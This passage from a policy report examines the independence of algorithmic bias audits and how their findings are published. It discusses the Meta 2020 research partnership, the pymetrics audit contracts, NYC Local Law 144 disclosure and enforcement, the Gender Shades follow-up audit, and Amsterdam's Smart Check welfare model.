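Facebook (2020) promised several safeguards. The researchers would record their plans and hypotheses before seeing results, and publish in journals that anyone could read for free. Facebook planned to share de-identified data so others could run their own analyses. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the work and comment publicly. The academics took no pay from the company.

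The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Changes to the algorithms had strongly affected what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but had not shifted their political attitudes, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future collaborations. He called the arrangement "independence by permission", a phrase he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press. He found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

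Meta had influence that the safeguards did not cover. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. *Does social media polarize voters?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports Wagner's comment that this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring and discourage regulation. Another possible reason is that the experiments were the most interesting papers. Recording the hypotheses in advance could not have prevented this kind of influence, because the order of publication can mislead even when each paper is accurate. Researchers could guard against it by agreeing on the order before they see any results, or by releasing the papers together.

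Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote publicly that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reports that some of the academics who did the studies disagreed with how the company presented the findings.

The company did not renew the partnership for the 2024 election. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that science "cannot rely on the whims of its subjects". The old permission still affected what researchers could publish. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released another paper from the 2020 project four and a half years after the election, again written by academics and Meta researchers together. In *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, a review of the whole project, Munger (2025) sees a tension between precise statistical estimates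 and knowledge that applies broadly. Even an honest partnership may produce a precise estimate for one platform in one autumn, which nobody can update without the company's permission.

AI evaluators are in a similar position. Brundage and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience, report that developers negotiate each contract privately and sometimes don't reveal who tested their models. Evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. This is evidence that evaluators face pressure, but it doesn't show how often they give in. Outsiders mostly can't tell, because they don't see the criticism an evaluator leaves out.

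The 2026 pymetrics study shows that unpaid researchers who depend on a company for data can still publish damaging findings. Bommasani and colleagues had an unusually strong right to publish, and they followed recommendations from an earlier paper on corporate influence at the conference where both pymetrics studies appeared. But they fear that such findings will make companies warier of sharing data. If so, a developer may choose a friendlier team next time, or none at all, and the published studies will make the industry look better than it is, a problem that only a legal right of access would fix.

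### Proposed standards

Several groups are trying to turn these lessons into general rules. Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed set, for audits of safety and security at the leading AI companies. They say lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait for a period before working on an audit. Contracts should use standard public terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

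Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that this alone is not enough. They suggest the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any one of these because there is too little evidence to choose, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

Some of these rules need adapting for universities. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client often counts as too important when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. The $104,465 from pymetrics was a tiny fraction of Northeastern's income, but the same sum could be a large part of one laboratory's budget, so the limit should apply to the laboratory.

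Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object to calling an auditor simply "independent" or "not independent". They grade three aspects of an audit from 0 to 3. One is who controls and pays the auditor:

| Grade | Who carries out the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation |
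| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays |
| 3 | An auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

The other two aspects are whether an AI auditor shares components with the system it is checking, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if the only evidence were the audited system's own account of what it did.

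The lowest-grade rule is useful because it stops a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. The 2020 pymetrics audit would get a 2 for control and payment, but probably no more than a 1 for evidence, because the company supplied the code and data and could have changed them without leaving a trace. The 2026 study fits neither grade 2, because pymetrics did not pay for it, nor grade 3, because the researchers had no enforceable access beyond 30 days. The scale has no grade for unpaid researchers who work by permission, though much academic auditing is done this way.

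Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their scale for AI agents that act with little supervision, and say that software that scores applications for a human to decide on needs only a conventional audit. They also warn against quoting their estimates of how many faults each kind of audit would catch, because the estimates come from a mathematical model with assumed values. But their point about evidence does apply to hiring audits. They note that Local Law 144 defines independence only by the auditor's ties to the company, so an auditor with no such ties can comply while relying on records the vendor could have edited.

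The people who write these standards have interests in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* has nearly 50 authors, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work if audits became routine. METR, Transluce and Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, also helped to found the forum behind AEF-1, an evaluation standard that the paper cites with approval. Two other authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and the paper names insurers among the most promising funders. Rishi Bommasani, of the 2026 pymetrics study, is also a co-author. The title page lists everyone's employer, and a note says that not every author endorses every claim. The academics Ghanem and Al-Bander warn readers to keep the incentive in mind when someone with an interest in the assurance market proposes a framework. These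 interests don't make the proposals wrong, and people who do audits know best where the pressure comes from, but they are a reason to look hard at any rule that would create more paid work for auditors, and to ask companies and job applicants what they think of it.

### A statement of interests

Whatever standard an auditor follows, readers need the facts about money and control in one place, in the report's summary as well as its body. For the audit of a warehouse employer's screening software, the statement might read:

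> The employer chose us after talking to two other teams. It paid our university $60,000 in two instalments, both before we discussed any findings. The employer asked us not to test for age bias, and we agreed because it does not record applicants' ages. It knew that we would compare selection rates for men and women, but not that we would check its records against a separate count of applicants. One of us worked as a consultant for the software's developer in 2024. None of us owns shares in either company or has discussed further work with them. No employee of either company wrote any part of this report. We will keep the data for three years after publication, and a university archive holds a sealed copy for researchers who want to check our results.

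## Publishing, delaying and withholding findings

A statement of interests helps readers only if the report is published. The developer usually gets a pre-publication review, a period in which it reads the draft and may ask for changes. The review can catch errors and protect real secrets, but it also gives a company that dislikes the findings a last chance to soften them or block their publication. The contract should therefore state exactly what the company may ask for and how long it has.

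### What the pymetrics agreements allowed

Both pymetrics agreements gave the company 30 days to review a draft. Under the 2020 contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics could check the draft for patentable inventions and accidental disclosure of its proprietary information. Beyond that, it "may not edit the materials or limit dissemination of the research results". If pymetrics did not respond in time, the university could publish.

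The later agreement, which Bommasani and colleagues print in an appendix, makes the lead researcher "free to publish and otherwise publicly disclose the Results" on certain conditions. The main one is that the company may require the researcher "to delete any Company Confidential Information".

| | 2020 contract | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may remove | Proprietary information that it identifies in writing | Information it supplied in writing and marked "Confidential" |
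| Extra delay for a patent application | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Repairs the company makes after bad findings | The publication must mention them | The publication must mention them |
| Who must keep the draft secret | The company | The researchers |
| Who bears losses | The university owes no lost profits, and never more than the fee | The university covers the company's losses from claims over its use of the data |

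A company could strike out any finding if its contract with the auditors defined confidential information broadly enough. The 2020 contract defined pymetrics's data, source code, trade secrets and know-how as confidential, but excluded information that the project produced. An impact ratio that the auditors calculated was therefore not confidential, and pymetrics would have had little basis for removing it. If the contract had protected "all non-public information about the product", the company could have called a bad ratio confidential.

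Brookings notes that the source code, data and documentation from the 2020 audit remained under a nondisclosure agreement, so readers can follow the auditors' reasoning but cannot rerun their tests.

The 2020 contract also required pymetrics to keep the draft secret, so the company could not publicly attack the findings before anyone else had read them. The later agreement puts this duty on the university and the lead researcher instead, which may be a drafting mistake. Researchers with a clause like the later one should mark their draft "Confidential", so that the agreement's general rules on confidential information bind the company too.

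The terms on liability could matter more. Suppose rejected applicants sued pymetrics after reading the 2026 study. The company might argue that the claim arose from the university's use of the data, and that the university had to cover the cost. The argument could well fail, but it might make a university's lawyers nervous about publishing. An auditor should ask for wording that excludes claims about the company's own conduct.

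Neither review could delay publication for long. In 2020 the final report was due by September 29. If the auditors had sent pymetrics the draft that day, the review would have ended on October 29, and a patent application could have delayed the report until November 28 at the latest. Under both agreements, the company could still use that time to prepare a rebuttal or try to change the researchers' minds.

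### Time to repair

Both agreements allowed pymetrics to start fixing a problem as soon as it saw a negative finding and to have its efforts recorded in the publication. This is reasonable because applicants benefit from early repairs, and a company that can show it has responded has less reason to fight the report.

However, neither agreement required the company to prove that a repair had worked. If the auditors write that the company "has since corrected the problem", readers will assume they tested the repair. Suppose version 3 of a screener has an impact ratio of 0.72 for Black applicants, and the company retrains it as version 4 during the review and measures 0.85. The report should still give 0.72 as its finding. It can add that the company reports 0.85 for version 4, which the auditors have not tested. It should also state whether the company will reconsider the people whom version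 3 rejected, because retraining the model does not reverse those decisions.

Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, since attackers could use the information. There is less reason to delay publishing evidence of bias. Few people could exploit the finding that a screener rejects too many Black applicants, and the screener keeps rejecting them during the delay. In the pymetrics records, an average of roughly 240 more applications a month from Black applicants and 600 more from Asian applicants would have advanced if recommendation rates at the affected positions had been equal.

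The review period is usually a small part of the delay. Bommasani and colleagues presented their findings three and a half years after the last pymetrics record. If an auditor finds a serious disparity early in a long project, it makes sense to tell the company and the employers then, and to record the date, instead of waiting until the paper is finished.

### From draft to release

The following steps suit an audit done under contract. An outside auditor without a contract doesn't have to let the developer review the findings, but can still send it the main figures a week or two before publication to catch mistakes.

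1. Save a dated copy of the draft, the results and the code before anyone at the company sees them. If the findings later change, the auditors can then show what changed and why.
2. Send the company the whole draft, marked confidential, and name the publication date.
3. Allow 30 days for the company to list any confidential passages, with a reason for each. Remove only what the contract protects, and leave a visible mark and a short explanation wherever something is missing. Name a neutral person in the contract to settle disputes.
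4. Handle factual corrections separately. Ask for evidence, correct real errors, and keep a log of every request and its outcome. Publish the log with the report.
5. Record any repairs as the company's own account unless there has been time to test them.
6. Invite a reply of a fixed length and print it unedited beside the report. The auditors can answer it, but should not rewrite it.
7. Publish on the date named in step 2, whether or not the reply has arrived. Put the report in a public archive at a permanent address, and date any later corrections.

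### What the report must contain

A reader who wants to check an audit needs details beyond its conclusion. The table draws partly on recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues, who tried to extract such details from New York's published audits.

| What to report | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The system's name, version and date of first use | Whether the findings apply to the software now in use |
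| The source and dates of the data, and how the auditors selected them | Whether the audit skipped an awkward period or employer |
| The jobs covered and the cut-offs that employers used | Whether the result describes any real hiring decision |
| Numbers assessed and selected in every group, including people of unknown race or sex | The selection rates, ratios and significance tests |
| Every planned test and its result, including those that found no difference | Whether the auditors picked the results they liked |
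| What the audit excluded, why, and at whose request | What a good result leaves open |
| Funding, contract terms and the auditors' interests | Who could have influenced the work |
| Each redaction and its reason | Whether the company removed secrets or findings |
| The company's reply and reported repairs | Which claims the auditors have tested themselves |
| The code, and the data or a way to apply for them | Whether the same analysis gives the same answer |

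Auditors are often tempted to leave out null results, meaning tests that found no significant difference between groups. A null result may mean that the groups fared alike or that there were too few people to tell, so each one needs a confidence interval. Leaving out null results makes systems look more biased than they are, the opposite of what happens when a company hides bad news. If ten teams test a fair screener and only the one with a chance finding publishes, the screener will look biased.

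The counts are worth insisting on because readers can use them to find mistakes that ratios alone would not reveal. Gerchick and colleagues found New York audits in which the stated selection rate did not match the numbers in the same table. The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) include model tables with invented data, and even these contain a similar error. The table by race shows that the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50%, for an impact ratio of 0.97. The table by race and sex shows 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, which makes 172 of 395, or 44%. The ratio to white applicants would then be 0.84. Missing information about sex could explain the 13 extra applicants in the first table, but not the 32 extra selections.

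### The HireVue report

After ORCAA audited one of HireVue's assessments, HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement and misrepresented it in a press release, according to Brookings. Brookings adds that the report itself acknowledged that the assessment was not representative of HireVue's models and that the audit did not evaluate the types most likely to produce biased results.

HireVue answered that the report was available and that the press release had stated its limits. But a reader who had accepted the nondisclosure terms might not be free to quote the report to correct the press release, which would make the report of little use in public debate. Journalists and applicants would then have to rely on the company's summary or on critics' descriptions.

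The 2020 pymetrics contract guarded against this in two ways. The company could distribute the final report only as a whole. After the first press release, it also needed Northeastern's written approval to use the university's name in publicity, although it could accurately state that the relationship existed. These terms did not prevent the later dispute over the phrase "third-party audit", but critics could at least read the report and base their arguments on it.

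Brookings fairly describes the HireVue audit as slightly more open than a purely private review. An auditor whose client wants the same terms should ask for permission to correct public misstatements, or bar the client from publishing anything about the audit unless it also publishes the report.

### What Local Law 144 makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 takes the decision to publish away from the employer, at least on paper. Before using an automated tool to screen applicants, an employer must post the following in a clear and conspicuous place in the employment section of its website:

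- the date of the latest bias audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios
- the number of people whose race or sex is unknown

A clearly labelled link to another website is enough. The employer must keep the information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

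Employers have to publish only this summary and can keep the full report private. The summary does not have to include the auditor's name, the fee, the software version, the jobs covered or the cut-off the employer uses. The city keeps no public collection of audits. Employers do not have to act on a bad result. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The groups are tiny, with only 12 Asian women. An employer with these results could post them and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

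The employer also judges whether the law covers its tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each must publish an audit. An employer that uses the same software but gives the score and an interview 50% each, and never lets the score overrule the interview, doesn't have to publish one. An outsider can't tell from an employer's website which of these situations applies.

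### The search for posted audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers to correct any omissions. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

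The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect warehouses or shops. It also can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might use no such software, might have decided the law did not cover it, or might be hiding a report. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a report is missing or was never required. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another firm used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs.

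There is some direct evidence of withholding. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. In the published reports, only nine of the 386 impact ratios did (about 2%, although the paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%). One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It did not reply to the researchers, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

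Selective publication can make bad results look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of the audits find a bad result, meaning a ratio below 0.8. If 90% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 20% of those with bad results do, the public sees 54 good results and 8 bad ones. Bad results then appear to make up 13% of audits instead of 40%, even if every published report is accurate.

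Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection complicates this argument. About half of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers do post unflattering figures. Some employers may not regard a single low ratio as bad news, particularly for a small group. The auditors' accounts are good evidence that selective publication happens, but nobody knows how common it is.

Even the published reports were hard to find and preserve. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months collecting 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they excluded it. They could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. In 86% of the audits, they could not find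 the date the tool was first used, although the law requires it.

Some descriptions were also more confident than the evidence justified. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the audit's public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", including some tools with no demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

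They recommend that employers file every audit with the agency that enforces the law, which would publish them all in one place. Each audit would have a permanent address and a machine-readable format. This would make it much harder to quietly replace or remove a report, though it would not help identify employers that never filed one.

### Who checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

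Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP has not confirmed these violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted an audit, so the comparison is evidence of weak checking but cannot show how many employers posted no audit.

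DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and these rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who never see an audit or a notice also have little reason to suspect a violation. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

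In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check audits more thoroughly and to monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it would not set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found, although it might look at some.

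That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner early in 2026. DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research division. Most of the recent initiatives the law firm describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions, but the firm also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency asks.

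### Where else the law requires publication

Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to Wright and colleagues, and few laws have followed it. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes enacted AI laws in the United States as limited in number and reach. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Applicants learn from the notice that software will assess them, but not how it has treated people like them.

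The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly independent audits of their compliance, including how they manage risks such as discrimination. Platforms may remove confidential information from the public version. The audits examine a company's procedures and need not include outcome data such as selection rates.

Local Law 144 does not require developers of general-purpose AI models to publish audits. If an employer screens résumés with a product built on a language model, the employer is responsible for the audit, and the product's vendor does not have to publish one either. Whether outside tests are published then depends on the private contracts between developers and evaluators that Brundage and colleagues describe.

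### When withholding is justified

Companies and auditors give four main reasons for keeping findings back, and some are much better than others.

Privacy justifies withholding small numbers. If an employer reports that it assessed one Native Hawaiian woman and rejected her, people who know that she applied will learn the result. The auditor can hide counts below a set minimum, but must hide at least two. If a table of 200 applicants hides only one group and the visible groups add up to 197, anyone can work out that the hidden group has three. Combining several years of data for the same job may let the auditor publish the figure later.

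Trade secrets justify withholding source code, model weights and the exact content of an assessment, but rarely the results. A rival cannot rebuild a screener from knowing that it recommended 52% of Black applicants. Local Law 144 already requires employers to publish their applicant numbers, which they may regard as sensitive.

A developer that knows the exact test can also train its system to pass it. If an auditor publishes all 1,000 pairs of résumés from a paired test, the developer could remove the bias for those names and leave it for others. This risk is a reason to delay releasing test items, but not findings. The auditor can publish the method, the results and a sample of the pairs, keep the rest for the next test, and release them once they are no longer in use.

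Legal liability is probably the strongest motive. Under Local Law 144, the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a posted ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the posting rule is the smaller risk. DLA Piper recommends that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep legal advice from opponents in court. Such a review is a sensible way to find and fix errors, but it can also keep an employer's doubts about its audit from the public.

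Employers can fairly complain that the law makes them produce evidence that others can use against them, with no protection for those that act on it. Some will respond by not measuring bias at all, which leaves them unable to repair it. But secrecy harms applicants, who can't challenge a rejection they don't know was part of a pattern, and other employers, who may buy the same software. A better compromise would give employers a fixed period, perhaps 60 or 90 days, to repair a problem without a penalty from the city. They would still have to publish the original result, and applicants would keep their right to sue.

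A public register of audits would also help if employers had to enter each audit when they commissioned it, before they knew the result. In the example of 100 audits, the public would see that 38 reports were missing. The share of bad results would then be somewhere between 8%, if all the missing reports were good, and 46%, if all were bad. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 40%. Each employer with a missing report would also have to explain why it was missing.

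## Checking whether the system changed

A published audit can go out of date while it is still on the employer's website. The auditor tested one version of the system, on one set of people, at one cut-off, and any of these may have changed since.

The developer may retrain or replace the model. But results can change even if the model stays the same, for example if a recruitment campaign attracts a different mix of applicants or an employer with too many applicants raises the cut-off.

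Staff can also change how they use the output. Suppose a screener recommends 50% of men and 38% of women, and recruiters interview everyone it recommends and half of the others. They interview 75% of the men and 69% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.92. If the recruiters get busier and interview only the recommended applicants, the ratio falls to 0.76, although the software and the applicants are the same.

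An audit therefore doesn't stay valid for a fixed period. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a leading AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding expire when a key condition no longer holds. For a system that screens warehouse job applicants, the conditions might be that the employer uses version 3, that the cut-off is the median score, and that recruiters interview only recommended applicants.

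### The 2019 repeat of Gender Shades

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported the best-known repeat of a bias audit. In August 2018, 15 months after the original Gender Shades tests, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits of members of parliament through new versions of the three products. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

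| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

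The three named companies improved most for darker-skinned women, and their overall error rates fell too. This is strong evidence that developers could reduce the gap within months, but weaker evidence that publicity made them do it.

The main difficulty is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49% that year, it would have improved as much as IBM did, without having been in the first study. The two companies were also not a random comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the publicity had already reached it.

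IBM had also started early. In a response quoted in Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software*, it said it had already been working on improvements for nine months. The Gender Shades researchers sent the companies their results privately on December 19, 2017, and the press reported them on February 9, 2018. IBM released its new version after 66 days, apparently counting from the private notice, which would be only two weeks after the press coverage. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months and released theirs a day apart. Publicity more plausibly explains their updates than IBM's, though Raji and Buolamwini suggest that competition between the named companies may have added to the pressure.

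Researchers could isolate the effect of publicity by testing products from ten companies, publicly naming five of the companies at random, and later retesting all ten products. But they would then be concealing known faults in the other five companies' products. A more acceptable design would name all ten companies in random order, a few months apart.

The improvement was also narrow. The test covered only guessing a person's sex, and the first paper described the image set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune a product to it. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, mostly on a different task, matching faces. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The repairs could also cause new harm. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from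 Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Repeating a test on the same portraits does not show how a repaired system treats people in practice. Better evidence comes from Amsterdam, which built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that decision. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so being wrongly flagged can be distressing.

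Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's welfare AI project, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the main account. The city gave the reporters the model and its documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

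The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged.

In 2022 the city tried the model on 11 months of recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and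 found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. On the test data, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city then wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

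In the 2023 live pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing them.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports also says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024.) Team members had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

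### Why the corrected model failed in use

The failure occurred partly because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it flags 500, 400 of them correctly. If only 70 deserve it, the model flags 242, 56 of them correctly. Its error rates are the same, but most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

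The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, because the change in base rates would probably have hurt non-Dutch applicants rather than Dutch ones. The error rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch. Someone who deserves investigation can't be a false positive, so the higher base rate kept down the non-Dutch share of wrong flags. That advantage would shrink among ordinary applicants, few of whom deserve investigation in either group.

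The reweighting may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023. Investigators may also have judged cases differently, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The difference between men and women could be due to chance. If 800 of each had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, z would be only about 1.8.

The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. Correcting the model by reweighting widened that gap, a side effect the city did not look for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

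A team that tries several corrections and keeps the one that passes has partly fitted the model to its test data, so it needs newer cases to find out whether the correction works. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. A silent trial partly avoids this problem. The corrected model scores new applications in the background while staff decide without seeing the scores, so the team can find its mistakes before they affect anyone.

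Stopping the model did not end the bias, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the algorithm as out of use, but it still includes the claim of more equal treatment and omits the pilot's results.

### Which audits lead to change

In Amsterdam, the official who received the results had the power to stop the system, but many auditors have to persuade someone else to act. Birhane and colleagues compared the effects of academic audits with those of audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies, companies and governments, and found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts for academic audits of products and models used the word "accountability".

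Journalists had the most impact. Their work led to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaigners often succeeded in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Regulators could impose fines. The UK's Information Commissioner, for example, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Consultancies' audits had less visible effects. HireVue announced changes following the ORCAA audit, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

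Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit has more effect if it names a target and makes specific demands. They think this can matter more than who the auditor is or whether the audit comes before or after release. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. For journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, while for academia they collected hundreds of papers, many by researchers who never asked anyone to change anything. Gender Shades is also an unusual academic audit, with more than 3,400 citations according to Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The survey also can't show what companies would have done without an audit.

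*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studies systems that organisations abandoned. In New Zealand, a minister halted a model for predicting child abuse after research for an ethics review raised serious concerns. In the Netherlands, civil rights groups sued over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and a court ruled it unlawful in 2020. The cases show several ways evidence can lead to abandonment, but not how often an audit succeeds, because the study left out systems that survived criticism.

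Later work has not settled the matter. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adopts the survey's recommendation that auditors state why they are assessing a system, what they hope to achieve and how they will measure it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) still finds little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves once it is in use. Its own audit of a public employment agency tracks disparities across five years of real decisions. Checking whether a repair lasted requires records of that length.

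### What to record for a repeat test

If a second test gives a different result, either the system or the test may have changed. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The difference arose largely because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

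A good audit report already contains much of what a repeat test needs, such as the software version, the cut-off, the jobs covered and the counts for each group. To make the repeat comparable, the auditor should also save:

- the system's settings, and the full prompt if it uses a language model
- the test inputs, their labels and any random split of the data
- the formula for each metric and the rule for missing answers (Raji and Buolamwini left out faces that the software failed to detect)
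- how staff used the output, including how often they overruled it

The repeat audit should use the saved inputs and some new ones of the same kind. If the system does much better on the old inputs than on the new ones, the developer may have tuned it to the test.

### Language models that the provider replaces

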